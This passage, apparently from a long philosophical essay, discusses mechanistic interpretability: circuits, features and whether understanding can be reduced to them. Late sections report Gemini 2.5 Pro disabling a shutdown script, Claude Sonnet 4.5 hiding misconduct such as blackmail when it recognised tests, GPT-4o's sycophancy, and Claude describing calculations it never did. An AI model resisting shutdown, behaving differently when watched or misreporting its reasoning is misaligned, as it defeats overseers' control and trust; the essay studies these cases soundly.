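Other researchers have found many different circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben were at the market. Ben gave a coin to". They searched the roughly 32,500 connections between the model's components for a circuit, a small set of connections that still favours the right name when all the others carry nothing. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. Two of the circuits they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, were right every time but shared only 96 connections. The circuits from twenty searches contained 7,382 different connections altogether, of which only 11 were in every circuit. They conclude that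 a circuit is one valid mechanism among many, and that researchers should stop speaking of *the* mechanism for a task.

Their results also contain evidence for a common core. All twenty sets share 11 connections, while we would expect twenty random sets this small to share none. Those 11 alone give the right name more than 90% of the time, and just three of them give it 86.7% of the time. These three form a path from the input, through the first layer's neurons, to one attention head (a part that carries information from one word to another) and on to the output. Removing any one of the three from the full model makes almost no difference, but removing any two reduces accuracy to about 31%, which is worse than guessing.

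Chen and colleagues reply that good circuits exist without any of the three if we search for circuits separately on sentences that begin "Anna and Ben" and sentences that begin "Ben and Anna". If they are right, what looked like one task may be two. An ordinary search wouldn't reveal this because, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out, it averages over all the examples and returns a single circuit, whether or not the model handles the examples in the same way.

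The second perfect circuit also can't keep the model working when the first is removed. Removing the first circuit's connections leaves the second with all but 96 of its own, but accuracy falls to 46%, about what we'd get by guessing. Either some of the shared connections are essential or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. Chen and colleagues think the alternatives are all active when the model runs normally, but a circuit's success in isolation doesn't show this.

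Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. (Jingcheng Niu took part in both studies.) In their main task, the input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model should continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common tokens in some searches and rare ones in others. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between runs on rare and common tokens also had the effects we'd expect if the model processed both in the same way.

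To check that their circuit tests could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these networks, switching parts off showed that the two behaviors relied on different components, and the circuit tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed very small differences between common and rare tokens, or differences inside a component. More generally, how much circuits overlap depends on the size of their parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons are specific to their task.

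### What this does to multiple realization

Fodor argued that one psychological kind can have many physical forms, and Kim replied that we could then reduce it separately for each species. Real variety in the mechanisms inside a single network would be a problem for Kim, because separate reductions make sense only if each species has one mechanism for that kind. If GPT-2 used twenty different mechanisms to complete the same sentence, we would need twenty reductions for one model.

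So far, the evidence for such variety is weak. Chen and colleagues' circuits consist of different connections, but Bayat Makou and colleagues' results show that circuits with different connections can follow the same procedure. If the twenty circuits do share a procedure, the reductionist can say that it explains the model's ability to choose the right name. Fodor could respond that the procedure itself has many lower-level forms, and that a list of connections doesn't show what these forms have in common.

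There is better evidence of variety between models. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised a test of whether two models use the same procedure, which works without knowing what the procedure is. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task. If one model's internal values resemble the other model's as closely as they resemble those of its own variants, the two probably work alike. They first tried this on 600 networks, each built to use one of six methods to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks that sort the list averaged only 0.01 for similarity to networks that look for duplicates. On sentences like the one about Anna and Ben, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 with each other, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. So these families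 probably do the task differently, as Fodor would expect.

The 28-neuron adder is the reverse of multiple realization. Questions about months, weekdays and hours look like different tasks, and researchers had expected the model to use a different circle for each. They had to look inside the model to find that it handles them all in the same way. Reductionists count such discoveries among their best successes, as when Maxwell's theory showed that light is electromagnetic. The common scheme for modular addition also supports their view, because it begins to explain why networks with different weights behave alike. But the scheme concerns remainders and groups of candidates, and a defender of autonomy can call that a higher-level description.

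Researchers could settle the matter for one model and one task by collecting many circuits with several methods and comparing them in pairs. They would check that each circuit contributes when the whole model is running normally, then transfer internal values from one circuit to another using a simple map chosen in advance. If the transfers have the predicted results, the circuits are versions of one mechanism, and the reductionist is right about that task. If the transfers fail and the circuits also make different mistakes on unusual sentences, the ability is like jade, a single name for several things that need separate explanations. Fodor would have the stronger case if the transfers failed but the circuits still made the same mistakes, and nobody could explain why from the weights, the training or the task.

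## Whether understanding can be identified in features and circuits

Keller and Eisenmann point out that knowing a language model's hardware, arithmetic and training objective isn't enough to predict what it can do. Anyone looking for understanding among its parts has to look at the procedures it has learned. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz give the most detailed account of what to look for. Their 2025 paper sorts understanding into three tiers, and their 2026 paper defines it.

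### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as a grasp of connections. They distinguish tiers of understanding, each of which depends on a different structure in the network.

*Conceptual understanding* requires features. A model that has the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge must connect the bridge's name, a description of it in Chinese and a photograph of it. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to all three and reaches its highest values for this bridge, not for other bridges or landmarks. The direction also affects what the model writes. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

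*State-of-the-world understanding* requires a model to connect features in ways that match facts. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) explains how weights can store such connections. Suppose a "Michael Jordan" feature has a value of 2, and its weights to "basketball", "Chicago" and "tennis" are 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The layer then adds 1.8 to "basketball", 1.2 to "Chicago" and nothing to "tennis". It is natural to say that the model has recalled two facts about Jordan.

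But we can also start from "basketball" and ask how much each input adds to it. The layer then seems to be combining evidence instead of recalling anything. The arithmetic is the same, so "recall" may be only a helpful description. To tell the two apart, Beckmann suggests dividing the largest weight leading into a feature by the sum of all the weights leading into it, ignoring signs. If Jordan's weight is 0.9 and the others total 0.1, the ratio is 0.9, which looks like recall. If ten inputs have equal weights, the ratio is 0.1, which looks like combination. Beckmann leaves open whether real networks divide neatly into these two kinds. The second tier doesn't depend on the answer, since the weights link Jordan to basketball either way.

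*Principled understanding* requires a circuit that carries out a general procedure instead of storing many answers. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that does modular addition by adding angles on a circle. At first it memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose suddenly to almost 100%. Neel Nanda and colleagues switched off either the circuit or the rest of the network at different stages of training, and found that the circuit had formed gradually. The sudden improvement came later, as the training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

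A pupil who has learned to carry can go on to learn other methods, but the network's circuit is fixed once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz treat whether a network can discover a new principle while working on a problem as a separate question.

### When does a feature represent something?

The first two tiers assume that features represent things, which is disputed. Any system that predicts text well will have internal variables that correlate with things people write about. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic who compares such a system to a climate model. We could train a classifier to find jet streams in the climate model's numbers, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams.

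Beckmann and Queloz answer with the case of Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A move in Othello can flip several of the opponent's discs, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on which square. Li and colleagues first recovered the board from the model's internal numbers using a non-linear map, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. A map that powerful could have computed the board itself, so it remained unclear whether the model represented the board. Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear map works almost perfectly if the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Both teams also changed the board represented inside the model, for example by flipping a disc, and the model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

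These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the board. They don't fully answer the sceptic, because changing the numbers that make up a simulated jet stream would change the simulated weather too. One could reply that the climate model represents jet streams but doesn't understand them. On that view, a feature can pass the tests for representation without giving the model any understanding, so these tests alone can't establish the first tier.

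A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training gives features functions, much as Millikan thinks natural selection gives functions to a hoverfly's mechanisms. If a feature's function is to represent the bridge, its activation for anything else is an error. But training selects features because they help predict text, so it is debatable whether the feature's function is to track the bridge or only what people write about it.

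### A diagnosis by way of a disease

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In one case, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about. Its first choice was "visual disturbances", and its second was "proteinuria", or protein in the urine.

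Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. The model might have identified the disease and then worked out which other symptoms to expect, or it might have learned that these words often appear together. To find out, the researchers built a substitute for the model, replacing its neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They traced which features contributed to which others and removed the minor contributions. The remaining graph contained a path from the symptoms in the prompt to preeclampsia features, and from those features to the further symptoms.

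A graph of a substitute model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's first choice of symptom to ask about became "decreased appetite". Queloz and Beckmann explain that this is a sign of trouble with the gallbladder or bile ducts, the rival diagnosis that was also active in the graph. Suppressing the features for one disease therefore led the model to ask a question suited to the next most likely disease, rather than just spoiling its answer. This is hard to explain if the answer came straight from the words in the prompt.

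The preeclampsia result is limited evidence about the model's understanding of medicine more generally. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successful ones capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The result also concerns links from a disease to its symptoms, which are enough for choosing the next question but not for predicting how an untested drug would affect the disease.

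### A sum done one way and explained another

The same research project examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one path through the network estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit. According to Queloz and Beckmann, the first path arrives at a number near 92, and the second finds that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

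Neither path can do the sum alone, but together they get it right whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 would have led to the wrong answer, 85.

When asked how it got 95, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one it used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations but had to find its own way of doing them. A teacher would take a pupil's good explanation of carrying as evidence of how the pupil adds, but the same explanation from this model would only be evidence of how well it explains.

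Queloz and Beckmann call the use of several mechanisms at once *polyphony*. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a shared list of numbers, so mechanisms of very different quality can contribute to the same answer without having to agree. They think our habit of treating understanding as a single source behind everything a person can do with a subject misleads us about language models.

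### A rhyme scheme explained and then broken

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found a similar split without looking inside the models. When they asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, it correctly answered that alternate lines rhyme. When they asked it to complete a poem in that scheme, it put "soft" where the poem needed a rhyme for "out", although it answered no when asked whether the two words rhyme.

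They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give that definition and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. For many concepts there is therefore a small set of questions, which they call a *keystone*, that people will answer correctly only if they understand the concept. But a model that can misunderstand in ways no person does might answer every question in the set correctly and still lack the concept. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

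They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using definitions as keystones. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to use the concept:

| Task | Failure rate | What the rate means |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | Wrong about 27% of the time, since a rate of 1 stands for guessing |
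| Produce an example | 0.40 | Wrong 40% of the time |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | Wrong 40% of the time |

The argument assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it. This is plausible for rhyme but less so for some of the other concepts. A student could define the sunk cost fallacy correctly and still misjudge whether a forum post is an example of it. The models are also about two years old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

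Queloz and Beckmann don't accept that the understanding is only a façade, since GPT-4o could both explain the rhyme scheme and spot the mistake. They point out that the model might lack any mechanism for writing lines that follow the scheme, or might have one that other mechanisms overrode, and that the test can't distinguish these possibilities. On either reading, a correct definition is much weaker evidence of understanding from such a model than from a person.

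### A taxi with a good map

Errors can also mislead in the opposite direction. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on Manhattan taxi routes to predict each turn from the starting point, destination and previous turns. The best network gave legal turns 99% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its routes, the map included physically impossible streets. The network also did much worse when they repeatedly forced the taxi away from its destination. They concluded that it was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

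Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of this network, which had learned from random walks through the city. They found a direction in the network's internal numbers for each of about 4,500 intersections. To test whether the network used these directions, they chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. While the taxi was at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the internal numbers and added the second's. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then made the move that would have been right from the second intersection. It did so in only 8% when they used the directions of random intersections.

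To test for streets, the researchers activated the feature for one intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's feature grew most. The feature for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of the streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

The network made impossible turns because its directions for different intersections overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. The signal for the taxi's position becomes weak late in a long ride when the destination is still far away. Such situations made up only 0.1% of the network's normal rides but 5.4% of the test. When the signal is weak, the feature for a wrong intersection can become the strongest, and the network chooses a turn that would be legal at that intersection but not where the taxi is.

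Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the network's representation of the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of successful rides with forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. So the illegal turns were poor evidence that the network had no map. Still, more than a quarter of the detour rides failed even with this correction.

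The result also doesn't extend to every taxi network. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off the taxi's position at only 12.7% of intersections in a network trained on shortest paths, and 17.1% in one trained on noisy versions of those paths. The original verdict seems about right for those two networks.

### A definition and two fallacies

In September 2026, Queloz and Beckmann proposed that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from *sound circuitry*. By this they mean some combination of features, connections and circuits that is suited to the task. There are four conditions:

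1. *It is present.* A version of GPT-2 trained to judge film reviews did well partly by relying on actors' names. Swapping in the name of an actor associated with the opposite verdict often reversed its judgement. It was right for the wrong reasons.
2. *The case activates it.* Some of the arithmetic mechanisms in Llama-3 respond only to a limited range of numbers and stay inactive for the rest.
3. *The model applies it correctly.* The taxi network fails here when it uses its map from the wrong intersection.
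4. *It controls the output.* Researchers found a circuit that correctly assesses whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the premises often outweigh it.

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its *hold*, meaning how reliably the model applies that circuitry and bases its answer on it. The taxi network has a detailed map, but its hold is weak on long rides. A network with a crude map that it always applied correctly might make as many mistakes, so counting errors wouldn't tell the two apart.

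They also name two mistakes in reasoning that polyphony encourages. We commit the *localisation fallacy* when we discover that a model does a task with a certain sound circuit, find cases in which that circuit is inactive, and conclude that the model doesn't understand those cases. But it may be using another circuit. When GPT-2 completes the sentence about Anna and Ben, certain components copy the right name to the output, and if researchers suppress one of them, components in later layers compensate. The evidence that one model has many independent circuits for this task is weak, as we saw, but the inference fails if there is even one alternative. Still, when the known circuit is inactive, we lose our reason for trusting the answer until somebody finds out what produced it.

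The *heuristic exclusion fallacy* is to conclude that a model doesn't understand because a crude shortcut contributed to its answer. This inference is often reasonable with pupils. If a pupil adds whenever a question contains the word "more", the teacher should doubt that the pupil understands it. But when a model adds 36 and 59, it gets the right answer by combining the last digit with a rough estimate of the sum, which is also a crude shortcut.

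The opposite danger is calling any set of shortcuts sound if it usually succeeds. An actor's name combined with a few other cues might classify most film reviews correctly, even though the name has nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. In contrast, the approximate size of a sum and its last digit do determine the sum. The definition therefore depends heavily on what counts as "sound".

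### Is this a reduction?

Queloz and Beckmann call circuitry sound to the extent that its states match the elements of the subject and how those elements depend on one another. The match must not be an accident, the circuitry must use it, and we need independent grounds for interpreting the states as we do. The circuitry must also be such that it would meet a standard of correctness as reliably as the task requires if it were applied correctly and left in control.

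A neuron-level description can show which circuits are active and which of them control the output, but not whether they are sound. If the city closes a street, the taxi network's circuitry becomes slightly less sound, though none of its weights have changed. Soundness therefore doesn't supervene on the network alone, much as being a dollar doesn't supervene on the paper and ink alone.

This rules out a reduction to the network's parts alone, but not one that also includes the streets. Whether a key fits depends on the lock as well as the key, and nobody thinks that fitting is irreducible. We can describe the network's map and the real street grid separately and then compare them. If the match must also be no accident, the reduction has to include the network's training history. This resembles Millikan's kind of reduction, which relies on history and surroundings.

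The standard of correctness is harder to reduce. Because the taxi network learned from random walks, its routes tend to wander, and it often passes its destination and loops back. This is good performance if the task is to predict the next turn of a random walk, but not if it is to take a passenger somewhere. Beckmann and colleagues found a direction inside the network that shifts it between extreme wandering and nearly the shortest route. We cannot learn from its weights or the streets which of these it *should* do. Its training history favours wandering, which would be wrong for a passenger.

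Similarly, a language model that repeats a common medical error may have predicted the text well. A doctor using the model wants a true diagnosis, so she can't take her standard from the training objective. Queloz and Beckmann say that the standard has to be specified independently, and in practice the people who rely on the model will specify it. The account therefore relies again on the norms that Kripke thought no list of dispositions could supply.

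A reductionist can reply that once we have chosen a standard, whether the circuitry meets it is a factual question. In the same way, whether a beam satisfies the building code is a fact about the beam, even though people wrote the code. This seems right, and it makes the account a conditional reduction. Given a task and a standard, facts about the network, its history and its subject matter determine whether it understands. But Kripke's sceptic can still ask what makes our own standard for addition plus instead of quus, a question the account has moved from the network to the people who use it.

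The definition requires only that *some* sound circuitry produce the output, and different cases may involve different circuitry. So it also doesn't identify understanding with any particular circuit. In Kim's terms, we get an explanation of each case without an identity. Fodor could accept that too, since he never denied that particular events have lower-level mechanisms. Those who think understanding requires consciousness will say the definition leaves out the most important part.

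The definition may also be too broad. A memorised table of two-digit sums would always meet the standard of correctness for those sums. Queloz and Beckmann could say that the table has very little depth, because it covers nothing else. But if depth comes in degrees, there may be no sharp point at which storing answers becomes understanding.

### From small models to large ones

Most of the circuits described here come from small or old models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the taxi network covers only Manhattan. Queloz and Beckmann treat the findings as proof of what networks of this type *can* learn. They add that larger models tend to generalise at least as well as smaller ones, partly because they have the extra capacity to form circuits for rare tasks, while smaller models use theirs mainly for common ones. They accept that this doesn't show that a given large model has formed the right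 circuits or relies on them.

In March 2025, Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work, and that the method captured only part of the computation. Many models now write thousands of words of intermediate reasoning before they answer. They go through their layers again for each new token, so a mechanism that solves the problem may be spread over many steps, with the written text carrying results from one step to the next.

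In a 2026 study described by Queloz and Beckmann, Venhoff and colleagues compared a model trained to reason in this way with its base model. They broke the written reasoning into a small set of moves, such as planning, checking and backtracking, and found that the base model could already make them. They then trained a simple classifier to choose the next move and adjusted the base model's internal numbers to match, which closed most of the gap between the two models. The training here seems mainly to have taught the model when to use mechanisms it already had, so looking for those mechanisms alone would have missed most of the difference.

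A model's written reasoning doesn't settle which mechanisms are in control either. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no trace of inside the model.

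## What follows for interpreting AI systems

The five positions suggest different things for interpretability researchers to study, though few of these researchers call themselves reductionists or eliminativists. Reductionists would start with neurons and circuits, and expect enough findings about them to add up to statements about what a model knows or intends. Defenders of autonomy would look first for patterns across the whole network. Those who think meaning depends on history and surroundings would also study the training texts and the people who use the model. On the pattern view, researchers can credit a model with beliefs and aims whenever this helps predict what it does, as long as they test the predictions widely. Eliminativists would expect new terms to replace words such as "knows" and "intends".

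### Working up from the parts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the kind of explanation that researchers want when they work from the bottom up. It has to be:

- *Model-level.* It explains the network itself. A chatbot that can search the web is a larger system with a network inside it, and explaining the whole system is a separate job.
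- *Ontic.* It refers to things that really exist in the network, as opposed to convenient fictions that help us predict its output.
- *Causal-mechanistic.* It follows the process from input to output without gaps. A correlation isn't enough, and neither is a general law or a statement of what something is for.
- *Falsifiable.* Some possible result would show that it is wrong.

Such an explanation is faithful, in their sense, only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. The schoolbook account of adding 36 and 59 gives the right answer but fails this test for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the model doesn't carry the 1.

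An explanation could meet all four conditions and still give us no information about what a model knows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves call neural networks "an exemplar of the pitfalls of reductionism", because we know every part exactly and still don't understand the whole. They warn that turning low-level explanations into higher-level ones may be difficult or even impossible, though they think this limit can be overcome. They compare this problem to one in physics, where it isn't generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from the laws of particles. If findings about circuits are like quantum mechanics, a question about a model's intentions may be more like one in biology or social science.

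The work on the games-console chip points to much the same conclusion. This is no reason to think that the parts can't explain the whole, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi still recommend looking for explanations inside the network. But they point out that the search relies on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its weaker form, it holds that people can understand most of what matters in how these networks behave. If networks use "alien concepts" that nobody can translate into human terms, a reduction could exist but be no use to us. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the conjecture is true, and they invite others to prove or refute it.

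### Starting from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott made the opposing case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather or a living body. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain what people do by adding up each neuron's contribution.

They also note that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of about a billion. If this were possible, they say, we probably wouldn't have needed such a big model. A short explanation also leaves out rare cases, where many of the risks are.

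Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott point to the field's record. In 2023, for example, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that were involved in one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts did worse. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for instance to make a model more honest.

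Williams and colleagues reply that researchers can dismiss the charge of reductionism, because a mechanistic explanation needn't favour the lowest level. Their reply doesn't address the argument from size. Potts (2025) responds to that kind of worry in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* by pointing out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that we built. They ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand.

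The argument from size rules out explaining everything a model does in one paragraph, but it doesn't rule out short explanations of particular abilities, such as addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where 28 neurons do most of the computation. Leaving out detail is also a problem for top-down accounts. "The model is being honest" is shorter than any circuit diagram, so it probably misses even more of the rare cases. Meteorologists don't track molecules, but they use gas laws that physicists have explained in terms of molecules.

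The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Representation engineers also look inside the network, and many of the patterns they use are the kind of directions that other researchers call features. But they doubt that we need to trace how those directions arise from smaller parts.

Critics of interpretability have a stronger case on safety. Potts defends interpretability but concedes that it hasn't come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no one found a circuit that explained the sycophancy.

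### Google DeepMind changes course

At the end of November 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons, including that progress had been disappointing and that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that act over many steps and write long chains of reasoning.

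The team also thought it had been measuring the wrong thing. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged largely by how accurately they rebuilt a network's activations, and learned little about what they were good for. It learned more by trying them on practical tasks. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built from sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

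In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team now tests its methods on tasks with today's models that stand in for problems with future ones, and that it tries the simplest methods first. One study the team takes as an example examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misconduct in Anthropic's tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misconduct rose from 0% to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

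Another example needed no access to the network's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. The team had taken Dennett's intentional stance towards the model and checked their prediction with an experiment.

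These cases show that researchers can sometimes explain and control a model's behaviour before they have a lower-level account of it. Such an account may still exist, and Google DeepMind accepts that reverse-engineering might succeed with more time. How we interpret the study of Claude also depends on what the direction represents. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but, unlike the successful one, didn't lead it to blackmail anyone. Unless we know what each direction changes, we can't be sure what the 8% measures.

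Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger shows you all at once how many of your assumptions were wrong. Knowing why a safety method works also makes it easier to predict when it will stop working.

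Gao points to real progress. In 2022, researchers traced GPT-2's ability to complete sentences like the one about Anna and Ben to a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 in all. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in models it trained to have few connections. But every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests that researchers can think of.

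One commenter on Gao's post doubted that anybody could fully understand a model. Even to answer one question with certainty, we would have to rule out anything elsewhere in the network that overturns the answer, which brings back all the detail we hoped to avoid. This is a good objection to claims of full understanding, but few sciences offer that kind of certainty. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post had the opposite worry, that Newton and Darwin could never have said in advance what their theories would be useful for.

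*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) suggests training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, with its findings passed through a short list of concepts that people can read. If this works, the assistant will understand the model and we will have its answers, so we will have to ask again what counts as understanding, this time for the assistant. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), counts the pragmatic and the ambitious approaches among six current ones and doesn't recommend any single approach for every purpose.

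### A log of beliefs and aims

Suppose a model's feature for earthquakes is active. The model may believe that an earthquake has happened, or it may have an earthquake as its goal, and we would want to know which. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers therefore need to find not only concepts but also propositions, such as *there has been an earthquake*, and the system's attitude to each proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or giving it a probability of 0.5.

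He proposes building a "thought log" that lists these attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. The log would therefore include only active or important attitudes. The idea comes from David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how we could work out what a man called Karl believes and wants from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but we have nearly all the equivalent facts about a network.

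We would also need a theory of content, which specifies the facts that make a state one belief rather than another. Chalmers finds two main principles in existing theories. The first is the *information* principle, that a state is about whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. The second is the *use* principle, that a state is about whatever it leads the system to deal with. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract notions such as addition or democracy. The use principle does better with these but often leaves several contents possible, as it did with plus and quus. Many philosophers therefore combine the two, but nobody has a complete theory.

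Current methods fall well short of producing a log of a model's beliefs. Sparse autoencoders can list the concepts "Australia" and "hot", but can't show whether the model has combined them. Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained classifiers that can detect which name a model links to which country, for example that it represents Greg as living in Italy, but they work only for kinds of statement chosen in advance. In another experiment, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", as we would expect it to if it had acquired the belief.

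Putnam's Twin Earth raises another difficulty, since what a system believes may depend on its surroundings. Chalmers suggests including the surroundings where we know them and otherwise using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". He avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by allowing attitudes in a wider sense, in which a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. This makes it easier to produce a log of a system's attitudes, but goals in this wider sense are much less useful for predicting what the system will do in a new situation.

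If someone could derive a model's beliefs from its computations and surroundings, that would be a reduction of the broad kind that Millikan's theory allows, but it wouldn't make talk of beliefs redundant. Chalmers thinks that an account of a system's algorithm will often predict its actions better than an account of its beliefs and goals will, but that the second account gives the system's reasons and also covers systems that work differently.

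### Could "deceptive" be a single feature?

Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is sycophantic. Chalmers points out that it needn't be the *concept* of sycophancy, because one can flatter people without thinking about flattery. A "deception" feature would raise the same doubt. It might respond to stories about con artists, or to something that tends to happen when the model misleads people, rather than to deception itself.

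Williams and colleagues report standard definitions on which lying is asserting something you don't believe, and deceiving is intentionally causing someone to believe something false. Suppose a model tells a user that a shop closes at five when it closes at six. If the model has the wrong time, this is an error. If the user asked it to play an unreliable shopkeeper, it is fiction. It is a lie only if the model takes the closing time to be six and asserts that it is five. If the user already knows the right time, the model has deceived nobody, although its internal states may be the same as they would be if the user had been deceived.

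So deception cannot consist in any single feature. A network might still have one direction that becomes active when the model takes a statement to be false and expects the user to believe it. That direction would be a very useful warning sign, but we could trust it only after tracing what activates it, which requires finding the model's beliefs and aims first. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell used a model's activations to tell whether statements were true, and called the result the model's "internal belief". Philosophers objected that this information counts as a belief only if the model also uses it, and later researchers ran interventions to check whether it does.

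"Honest" is even less likely to be one feature, because it usually describes how a model behaves over many conversations. Some cases also need an ethical judgement. Williams and colleagues imagine one circuit that hides from regulators a model's ability to write malware, and another that withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. Both circuits conceal information, but a developer should remove only the first.

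### "This model understands drug interactions"

Suppose a company sells a language model to hospitals. The company reports that a doctor asked the model whether a patient taking simvastatin for high cholesterol could also take the antibiotic clarithromycin, and the model advised against it. The advice is correct. Clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, so simvastatin builds up in the body and can damage the patient's muscles.

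Researchers might begin by finding a neuron that fires whenever the text mentions clarithromycin. If the warning disappears when they switch it off, the neuron contributes to the answer. But they could get the same result from a model that had only memorised that these two drugs shouldn't be taken together.

A feature for "blocks CYP3A4" would tell us more, if it passed three tests that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding:

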